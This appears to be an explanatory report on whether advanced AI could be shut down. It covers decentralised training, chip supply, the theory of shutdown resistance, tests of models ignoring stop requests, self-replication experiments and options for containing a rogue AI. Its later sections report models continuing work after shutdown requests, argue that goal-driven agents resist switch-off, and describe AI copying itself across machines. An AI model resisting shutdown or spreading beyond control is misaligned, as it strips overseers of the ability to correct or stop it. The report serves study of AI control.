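The team designed this for broken hardware, but a group that loses power drops out in the same way. If a developer spread a training run over sixteen sites and a government closed one, the run would lose about a sixteenth of its computing power and continue. The owner could still stop the whole run with one instruction.

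### Training over the public internet

Volunteers and small companies have also used these methods to train models together over ordinary connections. The table lists four such runs from 2025 and 2026. The FLOP figures apply the rule of six operations per weight per token:

| Run | Weights | Tokens | FLOP | How many times smaller than Grok 4's run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psyche Consilience | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10²³ | 1,700 |
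| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ | 1,100 |
| Pluralis-8B | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 2.6 × 10²² | 19,000 |
| Orion-100B | 100 billion | 1.1 billion | 6.6 × 10²⁰ | 760,000 |

Covenant-72B used the most computing. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) compare it in *Covenant-72B* with Meta's LLaMA-2-70B, a 2023 model trained on nearly twice as much text. Covenant-72B scored 67.1% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, against 65.6% for Meta's model, but did worse on several tests of common sense. Consilience scored 24.2% on MMLU, about what a model would get by guessing among the four answers.

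So the best model trained over the internet by March 2026 was about as good as an open model from nearly three years earlier. People already have far better models on their drives, so anyone who wanted a capable model after a shutdown would do much better to copy Kimi K3 than to train a new one this way.

Covenant-72B would also have been difficult to train without data centres. Each participant needed at least eight B200 chips, which people don't generally have at home, and the participants exchanged their results through storage rented from the cloud company Cloudflare.

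Pluralis-8B came much closer to using ordinary computers. Avraham and colleagues split the model into seven consecutive parts so that each contributor's graphics card had to hold only one. They compressed the data sent between parts about a hundredfold. Over 40 days, 330 machines took part, most of them with consumer graphics cards, and the run continued even though machines left 607 times. For each unit of computing power, it processed 63% as many tokens as a conventional run on H100s. But the model was small, and the company Pluralis still ran the services that admitted new machines and saved the model's progress. If a court had ordered Pluralis to stop, the run would probably have ended, at least until somebody else set up the same services.

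Orion-100B has more weights than the others, but Cruz describes it as a test of the system. The training run used 48 data-centre chips in five American locations and was stopped after about two days to save money. It processed about 9,000 tokens a second. Developers often use at least 20 tokens per weight, which for this model would be two trillion tokens and would take seven years at that speed. *DiLoCoX* (2025) reports training a slightly larger model, with 107 billion weights, over a network of one gigabit a second.

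Epoch AI found in December 2025 that the largest of these runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier runs. It projected that they would catch up in about five and a half years if both trends held, but doubted that the organisers could find enough chips. The largest runs up to then had used between 6 × 10²² and 6 × 10²³ FLOP. Covenant-72B, which finished the following spring, is within that range, so growth in the largest runs seems to have slowed.

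A shutdown could change this by giving many more people a reason to contribute. The largest volunteer computing project so far, the protein simulator Folding@home, reached 2.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP a second at its peak. In 100 days, that would allow a training run of about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, more than the 1.4 × 10²⁵ in the worked example. If spreading the work over so many machines took six times as much computing, the same project would need more than a year. Training this way would also depend on software improving sixfold a year, and on millions of people leaving their computers on for a project that their governments might have banned.

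An easier route is to improve a surviving model. Most of the computing in the later stages of training goes into producing attempts at problems, which scattered machines can do separately. According to Epoch AI, the company Prime Intellect used more than 800 machines to improve an open-weight model with 32 billion weights this way in 2025. The machines producing the attempts supplied four times as much computing as those doing the training. This method could recover some lost skills in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, but it would be less useful for knowledge that the surviving model never learned.

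### The chip supply chain

A shutdown would last longest if it also stopped chip production. With the factories still running, chipmakers could replace all of the five hyperscalers' chips in six or seven months. If the factories were gone too, the supply of new chips would fall to almost nothing, and rebuilding would take years.

Very few companies can make the most advanced chips. Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon design their own, but the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures nearly all of them, mostly in Taiwan. Three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make nearly all the fast memory that goes into them. The factories print the finest patterns on a chip with extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML sells. ASML delivers a few dozen a year, and each one costs well over a hundred million dollars and contains parts that only one supplier can make, such as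 mirrors from the German company Zeiss.

Even without a catastrophe, new chipmaking capacity takes a long time to build. TSMC began building its first advanced factory in Arizona in 2021 and started volume production there in late 2024, while all its other factories were working and ASML was delivering machines. Lithography machines could take longer to redevelop. ASML shipped its first prototype extreme ultraviolet machines in 2006, and chips made with the technology did not reach the mass market until 2019. A second attempt would be faster if the engineers and their drawings survived, but the first new factory would probably still take several years to open.

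Older lithography machines are more common, and Chinese factories use them to make AI chips for Huawei. These chips are weaker than those TSMC makes for American companies, and China can make far fewer of them. Epoch AI estimates in *Our latest work* (November 2026) that a large Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI site. If the older factories survived, AI computing would restart from a low level.

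Existing chips would also last for years. More than half of the 419 interruptions in Meta's training run came from faults in the chips or their memory. If each of these faults had ruined a chip, the cluster would have lost roughly 9% of its chips a year, but many such faults clear after a restart. Owners could keep most of a surviving cluster running for a long time by taking spare parts from broken machines.

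Meanwhile, the computing needed for a given capability would keep falling. If it only halved each year and no factory opened for four years, the Grok 4 training run would then need 3.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or about three months on 10,000 H100-equivalents. To prevent that, a shutdown would have to leave fewer than 10,000 in usable clusters anywhere, which means removing more than 99.9% of the chips that existed at the end of 2025. Stopping chip production therefore does much more to halt further progress than to keep an existing level of capability out of reach. Some proposals for a worldwide halt would limit production by agreement, which would leave the factories standing.

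### Whether advanced AI could be "uninvented"

In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued that nuclear weapons could in an important sense be uninvented, despite the common claim that no technology can be. They argued that designing a bomb depends on tacit knowledge, which people learn by practice and cannot fully write down. If countries stopped designing nuclear weapons and the last designers retired without training successors, that knowledge would be lost, and anyone who wanted the weapons again would have to repeat much of the original work.

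MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed American weapons designers, who described how much of their work depended on judgement. They also looked at how the bomb had spread. Having the plans saved less time than one might expect. Soviet spies obtained a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb in 1945, but the Soviet Union did not test a copy until 1949. Britain did not test its first bomb until 1952, although British scientists had helped to build the American one. MacKenzie and Spinardi qualified their conclusion because a later generation would at least know that the weapons could work.

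A later American case supports them. In the 2000s, the government needed more of a classified warhead material known as Fogbank, which its factories had last made in the 1980s. Most of the staff had left, and they had kept few records. It took years to learn how to make the material again.

The comparison with AI fails mainly because a trained model is a finished product. Building a bomb from plans still takes tacit knowledge, but somebody with a copy of a model's weights can run it without knowing how its developer trained it. Kimi K3, for example, would work as well as it does today if every AI researcher retired tomorrow.

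AI disarmament would be much harder to complete than nuclear disarmament because models can be copied. A government can count warheads and watch technicians take them apart, and making more requires scarce material. But a government cannot know whether it has found the last copy of a file. The skills needed to build AI are also more widespread. A few secret laboratories employed nearly all of the bomb designers, whereas universities teach the basic methods of AI and thousands of people have trained large models. Surviving models would preserve some of this expertise, since people could use them to explain published methods and write much of the code for a training run.

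The argument is stronger for closed models, because only a small number of people at a few companies know how to train at the largest scale. Very little of that knowledge would be lost in a halt of two or three years. After twenty years, many of these people would have retired or forgotten the details, and their successors would have to rediscover some of what they knew.

The argument that documents alone cannot preserve a skill applies best to chip-making. A chip factory cannot be copied like a file, and the staff learn much of what they know by running the machines and finding out why a batch failed. TSMC had every document about its own process when it built its factory in Arizona, but it still sent American recruits to Taiwan for training and brought experienced Taiwanese engineers over to get production started.

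## Whether an advanced AI would let itself be switched off

In every shutdown described so far, the AI has done nothing while people decided its fate. Many systems are like that. *The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) gives the example of MuZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind. MuZero does not know that people could switch it off and could not prevent them if it did, so whether it stops depends only on what its operators want.

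If an agent uses a computer, exchanges messages with people and knows that its operators may stop it, its own goals may affect whether it is switched off. Thornley uses words such as "want" and "know" to mean that an agent acts as if it wanted or knew something, so the argument doesn't require an AI to have feelings or fear death.

### Why almost any goal is a reason to stay on

Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, began with a robot whose only goal is to play chess, and argued that without special precautions it would resist a shutdown. Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, later reduced the argument to a single sentence about chess and added that a nine-year-old nephew had no trouble following it. Set out in steps, it goes like this:

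1. The agent has a goal that it has not finished pursuing.
2. It predicts that it will achieve less of the goal if somebody switches it off.
3. Some of the actions open to it would make a shutdown less likely.
4. It chooses whatever actions it expects to serve the goal best.

Therefore it will try to avoid the shutdown, unless doing so costs more than it gains or conflicts with something else the agent values.

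Omohundro's *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) mentions that roboticists often reassure nervous onlookers by saying "We can always unplug it!" But the chess robot could not play chess if it were unplugged, and its goal gives no weight to the safety of the person unplugging it. The computer scientist Stuart Russell makes the same point about a robot sent to fetch coffee: "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead" (quoted in Conitzer's *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, 2026).

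In 2012 the philosopher Nick Bostrom generalised the idea under the name instrumental convergence. An instrumental goal is one that an agent pursues as a means to something else. Bostrom argued that certain instrumental goals, such as staying in operation and acquiring resources, would help an agent "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations" (quoted in Thorstad, *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, 2026).

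Omohundro called such tendencies "drives" because they will be present by default, "unless explicitly counteracted". He accepted that systems with a few odd goals, such as turning themselves off, are exceptions.

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow doubts that the default is so strong, because something can be useful to have without being worth pursuing. A billion dollars would help most people achieve their aims, but few try to become billionaires, because the attempt would take too much time and probably fail. Similarly, an agent whose only goal is to bring somebody a quart of milk quickly would waste time by building defences first.

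Gallow then supposes that an agent's desires are picked at random from all possible desires, and asks which choices those desires would make rational. He finds no reason to think the agent is more likely than not to protect its own survival, because for every set of desires that favours one option, another set favours the alternative. He does find that such an agent would tend to keep its present desires, leave less to chance and prefer choices that keep more options open later. Keeping options open sometimes means staying switched on.

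*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) raises a similar objection to Alexander Turner and colleagues' mathematical version of the argument. Even if an agent would avoid shutdown under most rearrangements of its values, we can infer little from this about what it will do with the values it actually has.

These objections weaken the claim that nearly any possible mind would resist being switched off. They matter less for the agents that companies build, because developers don't pick goals at random. Developers train agents to finish tasks, which an agent can't do if it is switched off halfway. But they can also train agents to do as they are told, so the argument from goals alone isn't enough to predict what a real agent would do.

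### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines when an agent would prefer to leave its off switch alone. A robot is considering an action and has three options. It can act at once, bypassing the human; announce the action and wait for the human to allow it or switch the robot off; or switch itself off, which is worth 0. The robot aims to do what is best for the human but is unsure whether the action is good.

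Suppose the action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.9, and −5 otherwise. The robot's options have these expected values:

- acting at once: 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−5) = 8.5
- waiting for a human who always judges correctly: 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9.0
- waiting for a human who is wrong 10% of the time: 0.9 × 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0.1 × (−5) = 8.05

If the human judges perfectly, the robot gains half a point by waiting, because the human blocks the action whenever it would do harm. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove more generally that a robot never loses by deferring to a perfectly rational human. It gains whenever it thinks the action could be either good or bad, because it learns which from the human's decision.

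With the fallible judge, the robot does worse by waiting than by acting, since the human will sometimes block a good action. If the human's error rate is e, waiting is worth 9 − 9.5e, so the robot should wait only if the human is wrong less than about 5% of the time. That threshold depends heavily on the robot's confidence:

| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Acting at once | Waiting for a perfect judge | Waiting for a judge who is wrong 10% of the time | Error rate above which acting is better |
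|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 4.0 | 6.0 | 5.2 | 25% |
| 90% | 8.5 | 9.0 | 8.05 | 5.3% |
| 99% | 9.85 | 9.9 | 8.9 | 0.5% |

A robot that was completely certain of what its operator wanted would gain nothing by waiting for the operator's decision, and the slightest chance of human error would give it a reason to bypass the switch.

The size of the possible harm also matters. If the bad outcome is −50 instead of −5 and the robot is still 90% confident, acting at once is worth only 4.0, while waiting for the human who is wrong 10% of the time is worth 7.6. The robot now does much better by consulting the human, even though the human is no more reliable than before.

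Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give a general formula for a robot whose belief about the action's value follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ²:

incentive to wait = σ² × r − |μ| × c

Here r measures how closely the human's decisions follow the action's true value, and c is the probability that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is what the robot gains from the human's knowledge, and the second is what it would lose if something unrelated to the action's value, such as lightning, operated the switch.

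An agent should sometimes ignore its off switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, where it would be irresponsible to give the child an off switch. Designers also can't solve the problem by making a robot as unsure as possible about what people want, because such a robot would be useless. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a similar result for a robot that has to estimate a person's preferences from what the person communicates. If the person makes mistakes, the robot will refrain from disabling its switch only if it is uncertain about those preferences.

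This supports the plug argument for modest agents but weakens it for very capable ones. A system that usually judges better than its operators has good reason to be confident, and it will see more of their interventions as mistakes. Its main reason to keep listening would be that people still know more than it does about what they want.

The game also assumes that the robot's aim is the human's good, which nobody knows how to guarantee. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge another limit. In their model, the robot can learn about the action's value only from the human's decision. If it could find out some other way, it might disable the switch and then investigate.

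### Thornley's theorem

Thornley defines the shutdown problem as designing an agent that shuts down when somebody presses a shutdown button, does not try to prevent or cause the button press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. Thornley does not assume that the agent is trying to help anyone.

In the first of three theorems, the agent can leave the button alone, try to prevent people from pressing it, or try to get it pressed. These choices change only the probability of a shutdown. The probability might be 50% if the agent does nothing, 10% if it interferes to stay on, and 90% if it tries to bring the shutdown about. The theorem has six assumptions:

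- The agent's preference between two prospects does not depend on what else is on offer.
- If it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
- It thinks at least one step ahead.
- If it prefers A to B, it also prefers a higher chance of A and a lower chance of B.
- If it likes two prospects equally, it does not care how probability is divided between them.
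- It does not mind whether it has tampered with the button, only what happens as a result.

Under these assumptions, an agent will reliably try to prevent the button from being pressed if it prefers what it expects to happen when the button stays unpressed, and will reliably try to get it pressed if it prefers what it expects after a shutdown. Since the agent loses nothing by tampering and has no objection to it, the three options differ only in the chance of a shutdown, and the agent picks the one most likely to lead to the result it prefers.

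An agent with no preference either way could still leave the button alone. Thornley's second theorem suggests that useful agents will seldom be so neutral. It also assumes completeness, which means that the agent either prefers one of any two prospects or values them exactly equally. Suppose an agent's job is to discover facts, and it can discover zero to five of them in either a short life or a long one. That makes 36 pairs of one short life and one long life. For lives of the same length, the agent prefers more facts to fewer, so it can value each short life the same as at most one long life. It is therefore neutral about at most six pairs and has a preference about at least 30.

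The third theorem drops the assumption that an agent can tamper without giving anything up, and shows that patient agents will make sacrifices to do it. If the fact-finder would rather discover 101 facts in the next period than 50 in this one, it will also give up 50 facts now to prevent a shutdown that would stop it from discovering the 101. An agent with no patience would not make this sacrifice, but it would also be of little use.

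Thornley offers these results as a guide for designers, who can be sure that an agent will leave the button alone only if they make it violate at least one of the assumptions. The last assumption is an obvious candidate, since developers could train the agent to dislike tampering. Thornley doubts that this would give enough assurance. The agent might learn to avoid only the kinds of interference that came up in training, and it might tamper despite its dislike if it had an unusually large amount to gain. Nobody understands the inside of these systems well enough to check. The same doubt applies to a company rule that models must accept shutdown, if the company relies on training to enforce it.

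### Thorstad's reply

The philosopher David Thorstad replied to Thornley and others in June 2026. People usually bring up resistance to shutdown to answer the objection that a malfunctioning AI could simply be shut down. Thorstad argues that answering this objection requires showing that it is difficult to design a competent agent that accepts shutdown when carrying on would lead to an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or something comparably permanent. In his view, showing that agents avoid shutdown in some situations does not answer the objection.

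Instrumental convergence alone does not establish this. An agent may have many goals, and some of them, such as respect for people's wishes, can count against staying on. A catastrophe would also defeat many goals, including the coffee robot's if nobody was left to drink the coffee. The worrying conclusion follows only if the agent gives little or no weight to human welfare, or if its other goals outweigh that concern. Thorstad regards these as strong premises that need their own defence.

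Thorstad objects to Thornley's theorem with the example of a dog on a walk. The dog picks up something disgusting and would like to eat it, but drops it when asked. What it prefers in general differs from what it prefers after a request. Thornley's theorem describes only what an agent does before anyone has asked it to stop.

According to Thorstad, a request to stop is evidence that the AI should stop, because people who urgently want this probably have a reason. An AI that cares about people's wishes will also value carrying on differently once it has been asked to stop. Such an AI does mind about tampering, so Thornley's last assumption fails.

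In the off-switch game, whether a robot obeys a request to stop depends partly on the possible harm and on how confident it was beforehand. Suppose the robot is 90% confident that its action is good, and a human who is right 90% of the time tells it to stop. Its confidence should fall to 50%. If a good outcome is worth 10 and a bad one −5, going ahead is still worth 2.5 on average, so the robot will ignore the human. If the bad outcome is −50, going ahead is worth −20 and the robot will stop. This supports Thorstad's view that resistance over small matters is poor evidence of resistance in a catastrophe. However, a robot that starts out 99% confident will still be about 92% confident after the request. It will go ahead even when the bad outcome is −50, and would stop only if the possible harm were much larger.

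Thornley argues that it would be hard to create agents that always do what people want. Thorstad accepts this but thinks an agent that sometimes disobeys is very different from one that destroys humanity after people have emphatically warned it not to.

Thorstad also criticises a theorem by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar about agents in situations unlike any in their training. Krakovna and Kramar assume that an agent is equally likely to have learned any set of values that fits its training, even values that would make it behave strangely elsewhere. Thorstad writes that, on this assumption, an agent that had learned not to steal goats or garden snakes would be no more likely to leave an unattended albino snake alone than to steal it. Current models apply what they have learned to new situations much better than that.

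This reply is convincing on the burden of proof. Nobody has shown that capable agents would resist shutdown in a catastrophe, and this does not follow from the theorems without assumptions about what the agents value. But Thorstad has not shown that they would comply either. An agent might care about people and still refuse if it was confident that they had misjudged the danger. Anyone who relies on being able to switch an AI off needs a positive reason to expect that it will not interfere.

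### What tests have found

In several experiments, some leading models interfered with attempts to shut them down, sometimes even after researchers had told them to allow it.

Thorstad gives four reasons for caution about the most comprehensive of these studies, by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues. Nothing seriously harmful was at stake, so the study provides little evidence about catastrophes. It used only one kind of task. Once the instructions told models to accept shutdown, most of the remaining resistance came from one of the thirteen models, xAI's Grok 4. And researchers at Google DeepMind found that three leading models stopped resisting altogether when the instructions also explained how to comply.

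The models also complied when the researchers told them they were being shut down so that a more capable system could replace them. That explanation would be unlikely to reassure an agent intent on survival, so the earlier behaviour looks more like confusion about which instruction took priority than a settled wish to stay on.

Newer results are mostly reassuring. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) asked seven current models 63,000 times to stop in the middle of programming work. The models failed to comply in 0.8% to 3.6% of cases, depending on the setting. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 failed in at most 0.3% of cases in every setting. xAI's newer Grok 4.6 never exceeded 0.4%, which suggests that developers can train such resistance away, although the earlier study is too different for a direct comparison.

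The highest rate, 11.7%, came from Qwen 3.8 27B, the Alibaba model that runs on a single gaming graphics card. On average, the three open-weight models, which people could still run after a shutdown of data centres, complied somewhat less often than the four closed ones.

In those trials the models could check whether a request came from their operator. When Biyani and colleagues removed that check, the failure rate usually rose. For Claude Fable 5, it rose from zero to 23% in one setting. Some of the increase is sensible caution, since an agent that stops for anyone who asks is easy to sabotage. Several models that readily obeyed genuine requests also obeyed many fake ones when they could not tell the difference.

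Doubts about the sender do not explain every case. Some models confirmed that a request was genuine and carried on anyway, often giving the need to finish or submit their work as the reason. This resembles a very mild version of Omohundro's chess robot, though the reason a model gives may not be the real cause of its behaviour.

At a failure rate of 0.3%, an operator who told a thousand agents to stop would expect about three to continue. The operator could then end those processes from outside, because the agents that continued in these trials ignored a request but did not try to disable a switch. Biyani and colleagues note that they did not test whether an agent would act earlier to prevent the request. They also studied only goals that users had given the models, and an agent that had acquired a different goal in training might behave worse. An agent with copies already running elsewhere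 might have less reason to resist, since it would lose little if one copy were stopped.

### Remedies and what they cost

One remedy that follows from Thornley's work is to give up completeness, so that the agent has preferences only between courses of action that last equally long. It would rather discover five facts than four before a shutdown at noon, but it has no preference between a shutdown at noon and one at midnight, so it has no reason to interfere with the timing. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) also recommends incomplete preferences, along with utilities that let one aim outrank any amount of another. It treats the shutdown problem as a special case of a game in which an AI assists a person.

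Carissa Cullen and colleagues, including Thornley, trained agents of this kind in simple grid games. The agents collect coins and can press a button that delays their shutdown. They learned the intended behaviour almost perfectly by the measures Cullen and colleagues used. Thorstad objects that those measures don't capture a loss of performance, because the agents choose the length of the game at random and do as well as possible only for the length chosen.

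Suppose an agent can collect one coin in a short game, or press a button to play a long game and collect 100. An ordinary agent always presses the button and gets 100 coins. A neutral agent presses it half the time and averages 50.5. Thorstad compares its reasoning to that of a tax dodger who decides he will be better off keeping the money whether or not he goes to jail. The dodger ignores that paying affects his chance of jail, just as the neutral agent ignores that it could have made the game longer.

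Thorstad calls this loss a safety tax. Cullen and colleagues know about the problem. The loss occurs only where an agent can influence how long it runs, but that could include ordinary and useful behaviour, such as a delivery robot charging its battery. Whether the tax is worth accepting depends on how likely resistance is and how much harm it could do, so Thorstad wants better evidence before developers accept it. Losing half an agent's output might be worthwhile if the agent could cause a catastrophe, but a company might disagree if its competitors had not made the same sacrifice.

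Conitzer, writing in March 2026, goes further and proposes making shutdown the AI's main goal. Jarryd Martin and colleagues had discussed the idea in 2016, and Simon Goldstein and Pamela Robinson developed it later. The AI's second goal is to be helpful if it cannot achieve the first. Its developers place a shutdown button behind a deliberately weak barrier, inside a much stronger one. An AI with dangerous abilities can reach the button and switch itself off, while an AI of ordinary ability cannot and works on being helpful instead. Conitzer compares this to a safety valve that opens when pressure gets too high.

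The valve is attractive because it doesn't require anyone to notice the danger in time. The off-switch game depends on a person who judges well and then acts, but Conitzer observes that people may misjudge a powerful AI or may not want to give up its benefits. The valve also works alongside other safety measures, which could keep the second goal harmless.

Much of Conitzer's paper is about what could go wrong. An AI that wants only to be off might choose a destructive way to achieve this, or first create other powerful systems to make sure it stays off. It might also wait while it changes the world to improve its chances. Developers could tell it to shut down quickly and without side effects, but specifying this precisely is an unsolved problem in AI safety. Training might also produce an AI that only appears to have the goal its developers intended.

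Even a valve that worked as planned could cause problems. The AI might put so much effort into reaching the button that it neglected its work, although Conitzer thinks designers could make it give up after a short attempt. Worse, the AI might reach the button only after running for years, when people had come to depend on it. Its sudden disappearance could then be a disaster in itself.

Conitzer needs four strong assumptions to prove that the valve would prevent dangerous AI. First, any ability that could become dangerous must be enough to get the system past the weak barrier before it becomes dangerous. Second, abilities must grow gradually enough for developers to test a system that can reach the button but is not yet a threat. Third, that system must press the button at once. Fourth, the developers must then stop building stronger systems. Conitzer worries that they would instead strengthen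 the barrier and switch the AI back on each time it shut itself down.

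## Stopping an AI that has already spread

An operator can end a disobedient agent's processes only on machines the operator controls, so the "pull the plug" argument is weakest against a hostile system that already runs on many machines in many countries. Most research on how to stop such a system dates from 2025 and 2026.

### What the system would need

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) defines self-replication as an AI agent installing a complete, working copy of itself on other machines without human supervision. Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues, who designed tests of this ability for AISI in 2025, divide it into four parts: obtaining resources such as money, obtaining the model's weights, installing them on other computers, and staying on those computers for a long time.

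A capable model would be expensive to run. At the mid-2026 rental price of about $50 an hour, a server with eight data-centre chips costs nearly $440,000 a year, so a hundred such servers would cost about $44 million. A system without that much money would have to use other people's machines without permission, and their owners might notice a higher bill or a slower computer. A small model would cost much less to run but would be less capable.

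Keeping copies running may be harder for an AI than setting up the first ones. Owners update their software, change passwords and throw old machines away, so the system would have to keep replacing the copies it lost. AISI reported that the best models in the 2025 tests did well at obtaining computing power but struggled to install copies and keep access. Black and colleagues concluded that the models were not yet a credible threat but were improving quickly.

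Some spreading agents might not carry a model. *Personality self-replicators* describes agents that, at least in the early cases, would send their requests to a company's commercial model. These agents resemble Nguyen's harness, and the company could stop them by refusing their requests if it could distinguish those requests from ordinary customers'.

In tests, some models have copied themselves from machine to machine (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026, *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*; Zhou and Freeman, 2026, *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*). However, the targets were deliberately weak or the task was simplified, and small models often failed to finish. Air and colleagues note that they measured only whether a model can do this, not whether it would try to.

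Zhou and Freeman, who work at Anthropic, think small models may be only months away from spreading across cheap household devices. Closing data centres would do nothing to stop that. But they expect these models to spread slowly, taking days to double in number.

Outside experts disagreed about how serious this is. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, found "more than a hint of vendor exaggeration" in the work, according to Geo News' *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down* (2026). Zhengxiong Li of the University of Colorado Denver was more worried, because a worm that can improvise might be hard to contain. Jessica Ji of Georgetown University thought the possibility was reasonable to consider but said nobody knows how likely it is.

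### Whether people could hunt it down

How hard it is to stop an AI that has already spread depends heavily on how fast it is still spreading. Suppose the number of copies doubles every four days, which is growth of about 19% a day. If nobody removed any, a thousand copies would become about a million in 40 days. But the number would fall if defenders removed more than about 16% of the copies each day. If they removed 30% a day, they would reduce a million copies to one in about 75 days.

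The last copies would be the hardest to find, and Air and colleagues point out that people have to disable every one. If the defenders missed one copy and then relaxed, it could grow back to a million copies in 80 days.

Defenders would probably have the advantage. People own nearly all the world's chips and could guard new ones more carefully once they knew of the threat. Software companies can send a fix to millions of machines at once. Defenders could also use newer AI models and far more computing power, while it would be very hard for a system running on small amounts of stolen computing power to train a better successor.

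Many people never update their devices, and some governments might not cooperate with a clean-up. Even so, the history of ordinary computer worms suggests that defenders can contain a worm without removing it from every machine. Conficker, which appeared in 2008, infected millions of machines. Security companies and internet organisations worked together to cut most of them off from the worm's authors, but hundreds of thousands were still infected years later. Unlike Conficker, a capable AI might devise its own way round the defenders' measures.

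### RAND's study of three last resorts

Michael Vermeer, the RAND scientist who considers it trivial to cut off a single building, examines the opposite extreme in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025). He assumes that a hostile AI has spread around the world, or soon will, and is about to cause a catastrophe. In this scenario, the AI may be able to keep itself running without human maintenance staff.

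Vermeer considers only methods that could work worldwide and that the United States could carry out alone and at short notice. This rules out local measures such as cutting the power to data centres. Vermeer also excludes attempts to deter or persuade the AI, which leaves three options: electromagnetic pulses from nuclear explosions, a shutdown of the global internet, and specialised AI that fights the hostile one.

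**Electromagnetic pulse.** A nuclear explosion in space sends a pulse of energy to the ground, where it produces high voltages in wires and circuits. The aim would be to destroy the electronics that the AI runs on. Vermeer argues that this could work only under four assumptions:

- The pulse damages enough of the machines that the AI needs.
- The United States has enough suitable weapons and can deliver them.
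- The damage hurts the AI more than it hurts people's ability to survive and respond.
- Other nuclear powers do not mistake the explosions for an attack and retaliate.

The first assumption is very uncertain. Buildings weaken the pulse, and one with metal walls and no windows reduces its strength about tenfold. Large computing sites may be especially well shielded, so the pulse could spare many of them while damaging the electricity grid that everybody uses. Nobody can find out how much damage a pulse would do without setting one off.

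Covering a large area would also take many weapons. A single burst produces a strong pulse over about 100,000 square kilometres. The world has about 150 million square kilometres of land, so covering even a tenth of it would take about 150 bursts. Vermeer offers this as an extreme, notional example, and fewer bursts would be enough if the targets were close together or a weaker pulse sufficed.

The collateral harm could be enormous. People would lose power, communications and computers, which they might need to fight the AI, and the AI might recover from backups. Nuclear weapons would explode above other countries' territory. Vermeer thinks it extremely unlikely that all four assumptions would hold, and concludes that the method may not be viable. If the authorities knew where the AI was running, Vermeer thinks they would probably do better to cut the power to a group of data centres or a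 region, which would be a more moderate step.

**A global internet shutdown** would be meant to stop the AI from making more copies and to prevent existing copies from working together. Vermeer considers both interfering with the systems that direct internet traffic and physically disconnecting the networks.

Interfering with traffic might be feasible for a while, but the American government would have to take control of many organisations at once, some of them abroad. It would also work only if the AI could not find other ways to send data, which Vermeer considers unrealistic for a very capable system. Physical disconnection would require thousands of people at hundreds of sites and almost unanimous agreement between countries. Even then, traffic would probably slow rather than stop, because the internet has so many spare connections.

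A shutdown would disrupt payments, emergency services, traffic control, factories and armed forces, and the harm would grow each day it lasted. It would also "contain, but not eradicate" the AI. Copies with their own weights would keep running on the machines they had already reached, and people would have to find and remove them without the internet.

Even a partial shutdown could help. If it lengthened the doubling time in the earlier example from four days to twenty, the defenders would need to remove only about 3.5% of the copies each day to reduce their number. But it would also make it harder for the defenders to send out repairs, so the benefit depends on whether it slows the AI more than it slows them.

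Vermeer discusses two kinds of specialised program that could fight a hostile AI on the machines it has taken over. "Digital vermin", an idea from Vermeer's colleague Edward Geist, would multiply and use up computing power, leaving less for the hostile AI. A "hunter/killer AI" would search for copies of the hostile AI and delete them.

Both would need strong hacking skills, which Vermeer thinks developers could provide by the time the hostile AI had them. The vermin would also have to change quickly enough to survive the AI's attempts to remove them. Ideally they would have an off switch for after the crisis, but the AI might find it and turn them off.

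The hunter AI would have to defeat a capable opponent while staying under human control. These requirements may conflict, because an AI under strict limits could lose to one without any. If the developers loosened the limits, they might create a second AI that nobody could control. Unless that happened, this option would probably cause less collateral harm than the others.

Vermeer considers counter-AI the most likely of the three to work, but also highly speculative. Its main advantage is that defenders could give it whole data centres to run on, while the hostile AI would have to scavenge for computing power. A general shutdown of data centres would remove that advantage. Defenders would therefore want to shut down the machines the AI had taken over and keep as many others as possible running.

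Vermeer suggests that authorities could combine the methods, for example by sending in counter-AI, then restricting the internet, and using nuclear pulses only as a last resort. But even the combination might fail. Vermeer concludes that existing tools may not be effective against an AI that has spread worldwide, that countries should plan together before a crisis, and that preventing such a crisis is essential.

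### Containing the system before removing it

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, May 2026) sets out a framework for cases where regaining control would be extremely costly but still possible. It divides the response into containment, which stops the AI from spreading and doing more harm, and neutralisation, which removes it. Containment comes first because it can work without finding every copy.

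To contain an AI, the authorities restrict the data centres, networks, robots, factories and electricity it depends on. Gruetzemacher lists these roughly in order of how much harm shutting them down would do, from data centres (the least) to electricity (the most). Cutting off the power supply, which is literally pulling the plug, is therefore the most damaging option if it extends beyond a few buildings.

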